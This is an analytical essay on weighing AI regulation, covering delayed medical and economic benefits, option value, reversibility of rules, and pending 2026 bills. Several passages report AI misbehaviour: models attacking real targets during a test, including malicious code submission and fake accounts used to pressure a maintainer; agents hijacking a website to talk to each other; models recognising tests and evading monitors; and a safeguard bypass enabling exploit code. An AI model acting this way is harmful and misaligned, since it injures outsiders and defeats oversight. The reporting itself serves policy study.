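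Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis. If that record held on freeways, passengers who switched to human drivers because of the ban would face more than five times the risk of a crash with injuries.

But a safety record from all kinds of driving may not apply to freeways, where higher speeds make crashes deadlier. The average also doesn't rule out a rare fault that affects every car at once. Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of the recalls had no fix yet. A freeway ban that ends once Waymo solves the problem would do little harm, but a permanent ban on all driverless cars could lead to many avoidable deaths if Waymo's figures are right.

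### What faster AI progress might bring

Regulating advanced AI could do the most harm by delaying future benefits, which people can forecast but not measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the LEAP panel estimates the benefits of AI in the same slow-progress and rapid-progress scenarios that it used for the risks. The survey ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026.

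| Median expert forecast | 2023 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Rapid progress would therefore save about 1.1 million lives a year from the three diseases by 2050. Many panelists doubted that treatments discovered by AI would be the main reason in the near term, since people often die of these diseases because they are poor or have no decent clinic. Several thought AI might help by reducing poverty. They also expected the gains in life expectancy to go disproportionately to richer people.

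If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. In a related survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), experts expected US growth of around 4% a year by 2050 if progress is rapid. The median forecast without any assumption about progress was 2.5%.

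Suppose AI raises growth from 2.5% to 4%, and a rule delays that increase by one year. Output would then be about 1.4% lower in every later year. For a $30 trillion economy, that is roughly $430 billion a year, or $4.3 trillion over ten years even ignoring further growth. If the rule removed a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill every American, it would break even if the probability of that catastrophe were about 1.3%. A one-year delay could cost more than a thousand times as much as the reporting laws in the earlier example.

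Withdrawing AI that people already use would also be expensive. LEAP's experts expect that in 2026, American adults who use chatbots would want an average of $450 to give up access for a month. For 100 million users, this comes to $540 billion a year. A minority who would demand very large sums greatly raise the average, so most users would lose much less. The panel also expects average life satisfaction worldwide to stay almost flat through 2040, however fast AI progresses. Someone who cares mainly about life satisfaction should therefore put a lower value on the extra income, though longer lives would still matter.

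### Lives lost to delay

We can compare the harm from delay with the risk of extinction by counting both in lives. Suppose AI will eventually save 1.1 million lives a year, and a rule delays all of that benefit by one year. The total loss is about 1.1 million lives, even if the benefit builds up slowly. For example, if AI would save 500,000 people in its first year and 1.1 million in each later year, a one-year delay loses 500,000 lives in the first year and 600,000 in the second. After that, AI saves 1.1 million people a year with or without the delay.

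Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only the deaths of people now alive, a one-year delay that causes 1.1 million deaths is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.014 percentage points, or about 1 in 7,300 (1.1 million divided by 8 billion).

The three diseases cause only a small share of all deaths, so the true benefit could be much larger. The table repeats the calculation with larger assumed benefits. The last row uses Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day and assumes AI would prevent all of them.

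| Lives AI would save each year | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay | Reduction that justifies a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 0.014 points | 0.14 points |
| 10 million | 0.13 points | 1.3 points |
| 30 million | 0.38 points | 3.8 points |
| 62 million (all deaths) | 0.78 points | 7.8 points |

If the risk of extinction were 5%, removing less than a thirtieth of that risk would be enough to justify a ten-year delay in the first row, but in the last row even removing all of it would not be. The size of the medical benefit can therefore determine whether a long pause makes sense, although it matters much less for a delay of a few months.

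Measuring losses in years of life rather than lives gives the death of a child more weight than the death of a 90-year-old. If people alive today have an average of 40 years left, extinction would mean losing 320 billion years of life. If AI saved 30 million mostly elderly people a year and each gained ten years, a one-year delay would lose 300 million years of life. The required reduction in risk would then be 0.09 percentage points instead of 0.38.

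LEAP forecasts that Americans would live ten years longer in 2100 with rapid progress than with slow progress. If that gap opened evenly over 75 years, each person would lose about 49 days of life from a one-year delay. That is equivalent to a 0.33% chance of losing 40 years, and is more than 20 times the figure based on the three diseases. This estimate is probably too high for people now alive, because life expectancy at birth is based on a whole lifetime under the new conditions, and older people would miss part of the gain.

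The comparison also depends on the size of the catastrophe. If a disaster would kill 10% of humanity, or 800 million people, a delay that caused 1.1 million deaths would have to lower the disaster's probability by about 0.14 percentage points to prevent as many deaths, on average, as it caused.

All of these figures assume that regulation causes the difference between slow and rapid AI progress, but LEAP's experts were given scenarios that describe only what AI can do by 2030, whatever the reason. Progress could be slow because chips are scarce or because current methods stop improving. Karger and colleagues also told forecasters that regulation, social norms and other obstacles could delay the use of AI even after it became capable, so the forecasts for rapid progress may already include some effects of regulation. They found that experts disagree more about the economic effects of highly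 capable AI than about how soon it will arrive, so experts would still disagree about the cost of a rule even if they knew exactly how much it would slow AI down.

Rapid progress would also put lives at risk, and counting only the lives it saves would be misleading. LEAP's median expert thought rapid progress would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from 1% to 5%. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, that increase means at least 32 million more expected deaths. If the gap in deaths from the three diseases grew evenly from zero in 2030 to 1.1 million a year in 2050, rapid progress would save about 11 million people by then. Cures for cancer and heart disease could push the number of lives saved above the expected deaths, and the benefits would continue after 2050.

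Most rules would have a much smaller effect than turning rapid progress into slow progress. If a safety test delayed every new model and all its benefits by two months, about 180,000 lives would be lost, based on the 1.1 million figure. The test would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.002 percentage points. The death toll could be lower because hospitals and researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

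## How reversible each error is

The case for caution depends on how permanent each error would be, and on what a government can learn before it has to commit itself. The argument for precaution is based on the idea that a legislature can repeal a bad rule, while nobody can undo a catastrophe. This is only partly true, because governments have kept some restrictions on technology for decades, and people could recover from many of the harms that AI might do.

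### The value of keeping a choice open

Two economics papers explain why a permanent decision needs a stronger justification than a reversible one. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examines a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) reaches a similar conclusion about activities that permanently damage the environment.

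Suppose a planner can build a road through a forest this year, next year or never. Building it now brings $1 million this year. After that, there is a 60% chance that the road will be worth $10 million and a 40% chance that it will cost $10 million, because the forest was more valuable than anyone knew. The average is a gain of $2 million. If the planner compares averages, she expects $3 million from building now and $2 million from building next year, so she builds now.

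But if she will know the forest's value by next year, she can wait and build only if the road is worthwhile. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × $10 million, or $6 million, which is twice as much as building now. The option value, meaning what it is worth to keep the choice open until she knows more, is

E[max(B, D)] − max(E[B], E[D]),

where B is the later value of building, D is the later value of leaving the forest alone, and E is the average over everything that might happen. Here it is 6 − 2, or $4 million. It is never negative, because on average people do at least as well by choosing after they know the facts as by choosing before. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have used averages anyway. Henry proved that this leads to too many irreversible decisions, even by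 people who don't mind risk.

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the planner learns something by waiting. If she would know no more next year than she does now, waiting just loses her $1 million. She must also get the information while she can still act on it.

The road is an all-or-nothing choice, but rules on AI are usually a matter of degree, and the result holds less generally for choices of that kind. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one year to another.

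Applying the idea to AI also requires deciding which choice is permanent. Advocates of precaution think it is the release of a dangerous system, while critics of over-regulation think it is the rule. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, points out that a policy's costs, like its benefits, can be irreversible, for example when companies have to buy equipment that has only one use.

### A model with two periods

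A simple model can represent both kinds of permanence. A government decides whether to restrict a technology for one period, after which everyone will know whether it is dangerous. Let p be the chance that it is dangerous, and q the chance that a dangerous technology does its harm before anyone knows. Let L be the loss from that harm, and c the cost of restricting the technology for one period. If the technology turns out to be safe, the government should lift the restriction, but there is a chance s that it stays in force and imposes a lasting cost, K.

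Allowing the technology brings an expected loss of p × q × L. Restricting it costs c for certain, plus K if the technology is safe and the rule stays anyway. The government should therefore restrict now if

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × s × K.

If the technology is dangerous but has done no harm by the end of the first period, the government restricts it from then on, whichever choice it made at the start. The cost of those later restrictions is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison between the two initial choices.

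The formula assumes the restriction works perfectly. The $3 trillion rule from the worked example removes only a tenth of the danger over a decade, which reduces L from $3,400 trillion to $340 trillion. Suppose a needless rule would last another 30 years at the same yearly cost, which makes K $9 trillion. The table shows the minimum probability of the technology being dangerous that would make the restriction worthwhile.

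| Chance that harm comes before knowledge (q) | A needless rule rarely stays (s = 10%) | A needless rule usually stays (s = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 26% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 3.5% |

These figures are higher than the earlier break-even probabilities partly because p is now the chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology might not cause a catastrophe in the first decade. In the middle row, the chance of a catastrophe in that decade is half of p, so the restriction is worthwhile if that chance is above about 1.1% when s is 10%, or above about 3.1% when s is 90%.

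When the harm occurs matters even more than how long the rule lasts. Some LEAP panelists expected smaller disasters to give warning before a large one, which would make q low and favor waiting before restricting. But a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist shutdown would give no such warning, so q would be high.

The model also assumes that a government restricts a technology as soon as it learns of the danger. In practice, the absence of a rule can be as persistent as a rule. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. Some who expected a late date thought that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of government action. A one-in-five chance that a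 government failed to act on clear evidence, and that catastrophe followed, would have the same effect as raising q from 50% to 60%, and would lower the two figures in the middle row to 1.9% and 5.2%.

### Rules on AI that governments loosened

Nobody has measured s for rules on AI, but several governments loosened such rules in 2026. Colorado had passed a broad law in 2024 on the use of AI in decisions such as those about jobs, housing and loans. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* describes how xAI challenged the law in court, with support from the US Justice Department. On April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law. Lawmakers introduced a replacement four days later, and the governor signed it on May 14.

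Colorado replaced its original AI law before the June 30 effective date, so it never applied to anyone. According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care that would have required companies to guard against discrimination by their systems. From January 2027, it still requires developers to document how their systems work and lets people who receive an unfavorable decision ask a human to review it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The final Senate vote was 34 to 1, so repeal was easy once lawmakers had a replacement.

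The European Union moved more slowly, but it amended the AI Act to postpone the high-risk duties only about eight months after the Commission proposed doing so. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives August 2, 2026 as the date the duties were originally due to apply, so the delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and two years for AI built into products such as medical devices.

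The National Law Review warns against reading the amendment as a general pause. The duties on general-purpose models, including those meant to limit the largest models' systemic risks, stayed on schedule. The EU's AI Office also gained powers to carry out inspections and impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day a violation continues. Lawmakers loosened the rules on ordinary uses of AI and strengthened enforcement against companies whose models might cause a catastrophe.

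The US order of June 2026 on foreign access to Anthropic's models was the shortest-lived restriction of the three. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted on June 12, three days after the model's release, because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. They had got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could do the same things. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and users regained access to Fable the next day.

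If Anthropic's account is right, the government corrected a largely needless restriction in under three weeks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the danger as small, though it reports that government researchers who tested the safeguards also considered them very strong.

Some costs outlasted the order. The new filter blocks more harmless requests from programmers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick added that his department could bring the restrictions back. A company then has to plan around a rule that is no longer in force, so K can be greater than zero even after repeal.

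Two of these three cases concern rules that had not yet taken effect. Lawmakers probably find it easier to drop such a rule than one that has been in force for ten years, by which time inspectors' jobs depend on it and large companies have already paid to comply. The cases suggest s is low in a rule's first months, but they are weak evidence about its value later.

Another problem is that the model assumes a government lifts a rule because it has learned that the technology is safe. Only the US order ended after a specific repair and a test of whether it worked. Colorado replaced its law because of a lawsuit, opposition from the federal government and doubts about the law's breadth, and the EU wanted to make its companies more competitive. A government that drops needless rules for such reasons might drop necessary ones too. If there were a 30% chance that it would drop a necessary rule,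 and catastrophe followed, the restriction would avoid only 70% of the expected loss in the model and postpone the rest. The break-even figure would then rise from 2.3% to about 3.3%.

### Restrictions that lasted

Critics of over-regulation can point to nuclear power. In 2012, US regulators approved building new reactors for the first time since 1978, and the first of these began commercial operation in 2023. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 after a referendum, and voters rejected a return in 2011. Germany shut its remaining plants in 2023, while it was trying to burn less coal and gas.

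Regulation was only part of the cause. American utilities were already canceling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. Later, cheap gas made new reactors hard to justify. Even where rules were not the main obstacle, the industry lost experienced builders and suppliers during the long gap. A government could not restore them by changing the law, so that part of K remains when s is zero.

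Genetically modified crops are a better test of whether governments lift restrictions once there is evidence of safety. The European Union stopped approving new ones in 1998 and resumed in 2004. In 2015, it let member states ban growing them even if EU scientists considered them safe, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory. The following year, the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed hundreds of studies and found no solid evidence that the modified crops on the market were more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones. The bans stayed in place, and more than 20 years after the first restrictions, European farmers still grew only one modified crop commercially, a type of maize.

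Some supporters of the bans on genetically modified crops had reasons other than food safety, such as opposition to the companies that sell the seeds, so new safety evidence would not have changed their minds. Many people also oppose AI for reasons other than safety. Someone who dislikes AI because it threatens jobs or copyright might defend a safety rule long after the danger had passed.

These cases are all well known, and people remember nuclear power and modified crops partly because the restrictions lasted so long. A fair estimate of s would need a sample of all restrictions on new technologies, including the forgotten ones. Until someone collects one, any value between 10% and 90% seems defensible, and that range is enough to decide many of the cases in the table.

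A legislature can try to lower s by giving a rule an expiry date, so that supporters have to win a vote to keep it. This doesn't always work as intended. The US Congress gave parts of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date but repeatedly renewed them, until some lapsed in 2020 during a dispute over how to change them. A safety rule could lapse in the same way, even if the danger had not passed.

### How far people could recover from AI's harms

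The other half of the premise, that nobody can undo a catastrophe, is true of some AI harms and not of others.

| Harm | What people could still do | What they could not get back |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty AI product | Withdraw or repair it | Losses it has already caused |
| Published model weights | Build defenses until the model is outdated | Copies in circulation |
| Entrenched dependence on AI | Retrain staff and rebuild older methods, at growing cost | Skills and institutions that disappeared |
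| Loss of control over AI systems | Contain them, if people still have the means | Possibly all influence over the future |
| Extinction | Nothing | Everything |

Anthropic could withdraw Fable on the day of the order because outsiders could use the model only through servers. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with a copy and enough computing power could have kept running it. A government can therefore intervene only before weights are published. The damage may not be permanent, because software companies can fix the weaknesses that a model finds, but a recipe for a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer.

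Dependence develops more gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman's example was schools that could not give up language models even after finding them harmful. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only when no realistic way back remains. Until then, people may still have the right to overrule the systems, alternatives to replace them with, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The loss could become permanent without any disaster and while people are prosperous. A regulator could check for this danger, for example by requiring a hospital to show once a year that it can treat patients for a week without AI.

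Loss of control also comes in degrees. When models left their test environments in 2026, people contained them and investigated the incidents. A system that had copied itself to thousands of computers, or that ran a power grid nobody could operate without it, would be much harder to stop.

Sienicki and Sienicki think an argument about extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. People live in different places and conditions, so a war or a collapse of communications would not automatically kill everyone. The other two outcomes they treat as permanent are disempowerment and a collapse from which civilization never recovers.

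LEAP's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity, could therefore include many disasters from which society would recover. Irreversibility is only a weak argument for precautions against such disasters, because survivors could change the rules afterward. The size of the loss may still justify the precautions. If one American in ten died, the loss would be $340 trillion at $10 million a life, more than 100 times the rule's $3 trillion cost.

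### What delay makes permanent

Deaths that occur because treatments arrive late are permanent. The two-period model includes these deaths in c, values each life the same as in L, and gives no extra weight to either group of deaths for being permanent.

A country that loses its lead over a rival may also be unable to regain it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that put the leading country four to eight months ahead. If the leader stopped improving its best models, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. A country that falls behind in AI might not be able to catch up by copying the leader, as companies in most industries can. Better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, so whoever is ahead could pull further away.

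A government could add the risk of losing its lead to the cost of restriction. Suppose a decade of the $3 trillion rule brings a 20% chance of losing a lead worth $5 trillion. The expected cost rises by $1 trillion, and the break-even figure rises from 2.3% to about 2.9%. Both inputs are invented, and someone who thought the rival would use its lead to conquer other countries would choose a far larger sum. But a rule that slowed development by a few weeks would put very little of a six-month lead at risk.

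### Does waiting bring knowledge?

Option value depends on learning, so a restriction that prevents people from learning has much less of it. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that regulators mostly learn about AI's harms from its use in the real world. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. If Gans is right, faster adoption brings the benefits and reveals the harms sooner. His case is stronger when people can reverse adoption.

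Acemoglu and Lensman reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that knowledge arrives at the same speed either way. Gans's assumption seems closer to the truth for products that a company can withdraw. It is dangerous for the last two rows of the table, where the first clear evidence of harm might come too late to act on. Gans partly accepts this. In *The right way to regulate AI* (Oman Observer, 2024), he recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage, and changes to institutions and infrastructure that would make it easier to stop using AI.

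In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning both from using a technology and from waiting. A company decides how widely to use the technology and can never reduce that level later, so wider use might lock in harm, while waiting delays the benefits. Some side effects appear only after a technology has been in wide use for a while, so neither kind of learning can fully replace the other. The company may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others.

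A regulator can provably get the best guaranteed result with a speed limit that changes as evidence arrives. For example, it might allow a system 1 million users in the first month and 5 million in the second if no serious problem appears. The guarantee holds whatever the company privately knows, because a company that goes slower than the limit does so when it has reason for caution, which also protects the public. A speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon partway through, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. It would help reverse over-regulation, since the limit would loosen as evidence of safety came in. But the proof assumes a regulator who wants what is best for society, while the bans on genetically modified crops lasted because voters and politicians wanted them.

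Suppose a decade of restriction has only a one-in-four chance of showing whether AI is dangerous, and that otherwise the government lifts the rule and faces the same danger ten years later. With q at 50% and s at 10%, the restriction is worthwhile only if the chance that the technology is dangerous is above 7.5%, compared with 2.3% if the decade is certain to provide the answer. Requiring companies to report incidents and open their models to outside tests during the restriction could therefore be worth as much as the restriction itself.

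Waiting can help even if nobody learns how large the danger is, because researchers might use the time to reduce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their speed limit still works best in that case. They also assume that harm is harder to fix once a technology is widely used, which is another reason to start slowly.

Gan's model shows how much this depends on the productivity of safety research. He considers a company that must keep the risk of losing control of AI below roughly 1% a month and reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. In his scenario, the most capable model would exceed the risk limit by a factor of 57 without any safety research, so researchers have to halve the risk nearly six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. Development takes 18 months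 at full speed, so the company has at most 30 months.

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the six halvings take more than 30 months, and no policy can fulfill both promises. If it is productive enough, the company can do safety research first and then repeat its normal development. Its computing power would have grown in the meantime, so this development would take a smaller share of it than before, and the company could use the rest for more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years.

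The 75% and the speed of safety research come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If the true figure is far below his estimate, a one-year pause would use up the lead and leave most of the danger in place.

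## Whether regulation would lower the risk

The $3 trillion rule in the worked example removes a tenth of the risk. Nobody has measured this share, r, for any rule on AI. It could be much smaller than a tenth, and it would be negative if the rule made a catastrophe more likely.

An official can estimate r by breaking it into parts. Let s be the share of the danger that comes from AI systems the rule covers, d the chance that officials notice a dangerous system in time, and a the chance that they then stop it. Let b be any new danger the rule creates, as a share of the original risk. Then

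r = s × d × a − b.

Suppose half the danger comes from systems the rule covers, officials notice 40% of the dangerous ones in time, and they stop half of those. If the rule has no side effects, r is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. If the rule also creates new danger equal to 4% of the original risk, r falls to 6%, and the break-even probability rises from 0.9% to 1.5%. If the new danger exceeds 10% of the original risk, the rule increases the overall risk, so it does harm even if it costs nothing.

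*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a general reason to think r can be positive. Amodei argues that the danger depends heavily on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in that view, but it's hard to dispute that good safeguards make a model harder to misuse. That doesn't show whether a particular law would improve the safeguards.

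### How a rule can fail

Critics often warn that strict rules would drive AI development to other countries. Suppose American companies account for four-fifths of the danger, and a US law cuts the danger from them by a fifth, which lowers the total by 16%. If work then moves abroad, an 80% rise in the danger from foreign companies would cancel that reduction. If foreign companies already accounted for half the danger, a 20% rise would be enough.

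Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker models and methods to steal. If the danger from abroad fell by 10% in the first example, the law would remove 18% of the total danger. Nobody has measured the effect in either direction. Their argument is strongest for a delay of a few months, because once Chinese companies caught up, they would have little left to copy.

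AI development can also become hidden without leaving the country. If a rule applies only when a company releases a model to the public, the company can keep using an unreleased model internally. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other. OpenAI officials knew about the incident for weeks before Reuters reported it in September.

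Lawmakers can respond by covering internal use. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models used only internally, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Officials would still depend on companies to be honest, or on inspectors to catch those that aren't.

Regulation could also make companies less careful. A company whose model has passed an official test may stop looking for problems the test doesn't cover. Suppose a test stops 30% of dangerous models, but companies relax so much that the rest become 50% more dangerous. The remaining risk is 0.7 × 1.5, or 105% of the original, so r is −5%. The test lowers the risk only if the dangerous models that pass become less than about 43% more dangerous.

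There is little evidence on whether AI companies would relax in this way. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly without a legal duty to do so, so these companies take some voluntary care that they might drop under a rule. But in a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether companies keep their own commitments. If many don't, companies have less voluntary care to drop when a test becomes compulsory. Keeping them liable after they pass the test would also give them a reason to keep looking for dangers.

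Critics of over-regulation also warn that strict rules concentrate power in a few large companies. The news site Common Dreams quotes Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a former Google DeepMind researcher who left partly because of "severe concerns about the concentration of power these labs represent." He was describing an industry with few binding rules, so light regulation doesn't prevent concentration. Concentration may also lower the risk in one respect, since inspectors can watch five laboratories more easily than fifty.

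Finally, a weak law can displace stronger ones. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft bill, the best federal framework proposed by then, but judges it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. Part of the draft became the FRONTIER Act, which as of July would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most capable models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. By December, Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

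### What testers could see in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had a serious incident in July 2026. It had asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity challenge. The models had internet access, and AISI had turned off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organizations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour.

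Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten cases, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found in its October report on the causes that no real-world harm had resulted.

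In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the challenge in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less strikingly.

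Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

The October report is good evidence that outside testers can find dangerous behavior before it causes a disaster. It is also evidence that regulators learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, safe models fail a test 5% of the time, and dangerous ones fail it half the time. A model that fails then has a 71% chance of being dangerous, and a model that passes has a 12% chance. If dangerous models usually recognize the test and fail only 10% of the time, a model that passes still has a 19% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator learns almost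 nothing from the pass.

Testing had a downside too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its work about two months later, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. During the pause, the institute could learn less about the dangers those tests measure.

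AISI's second report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), concerns monitoring after release. Companies often have one AI system watch another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. The report found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

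The escape tests measured what models can do when instructed, so they don't show that models would try to escape on their own. But they suggest that d, the chance of noticing danger in time, is falling under any rule that relies on monitors. That could be a reason to regulate soon, while monitors still work fairly well, or to prefer rules that don't depend on them. It also supports a narrower rule requiring developers to keep a model's reasoning readable.

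### Comparing the instruments

The table shows how much of the risk each kind of rule would have to remove to be worth its cost, assuming the catastrophe would kill every American. The disclosure cost is the earlier estimate for ten developers. The last three costs come from the earlier estimate that delaying faster growth by a year would cost $4.3 trillion over a decade. The $10 billion for running an insurance scheme is invented.

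| Instrument | Cost over ten years | Smallest useful r if the risk is 1% | Smallest useful r if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | $2.5 billion | 0.007% | 0.0015% |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | $10 billion | 0.03% | 0.006% |
| Approval that delays progress by two months | $0.7 trillion | 2% | 0.4% |
| Limits on growth that delay progress by a year | $4.3 trillion | 13% | 2.5% |
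| A three-year halt | $13 trillion | 38% | 8% |

These costs leave out lives lost to delayed medicines, so the last three rows are probably too favorable to the rules.

Disclosure duties probably have a small r, because a report prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it. But at a 1% risk, they have to prevent only about one catastrophe in 14,000 to be worthwhile, and they seem likely to do better. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, another cheap measure, would have a center in the US Commerce Department track how far AI systems can develop their successors by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

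Liability works less well when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. If a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers whether insurance could correct this. An insurer covering the full $1 trillion would charge about $10 billion, and it could offer a discount to a company that allowed inspections or invested in safety.

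Insurance can also make companies careless, since somebody else pays for the damage. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-checking. He recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, ideally from a specialized insurer that the major developers own together. He works for an AI insurance company, so he has a financial interest in the idea. Insurance could not compensate anyone for extinction, so any reduction in risk (r) would have to come from the insurer's inspections beforehand.

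Requiring approval before release can have a larger r, but only if the agency has enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement constrains developers only in proportion to the testing agency's capacity. If the agency could properly examine only half of new models, r would be about half as large. The institute thinks that, with roughly five leading laboratories to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch.

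Limiting or halting the growth of AI capabilities could reduce the risk more than any other form of regulation, if researchers used the extra time well and other countries did the same. But if the risk of catastrophe is 1%, a three-year halt would have to remove more than a third of it to be worthwhile.

### The bills of late 2026

No U.S. federal law yet requires any of these measures for the most capable models, but members of Congress have proposed nearly all of them.

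| Bill | Main instruments | Who tests models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audits and a power to block dangerous models | Licensed private organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Private organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | Binding standards, liability, a power to block models and possible limits on growth | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Sanders and Casar bill | A halt until a regulator exists, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | A new federal regulator would set the process |

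The FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the four. Its July version would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told the Washington Examiner that the bill's audits could expose trade secrets. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a November revision added a category for catastrophic risks from AI that improves itself. Because the bill sets no binding safety standards, its r depends heavily on whether officials use their power to block models.

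*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers among the parts of the SAFE AI Act. The discussion draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, such as the software maintainer in the AISI incident. Officials could cap the growth of capabilities or require human oversight, in effect letting them ban fully automated AI research.

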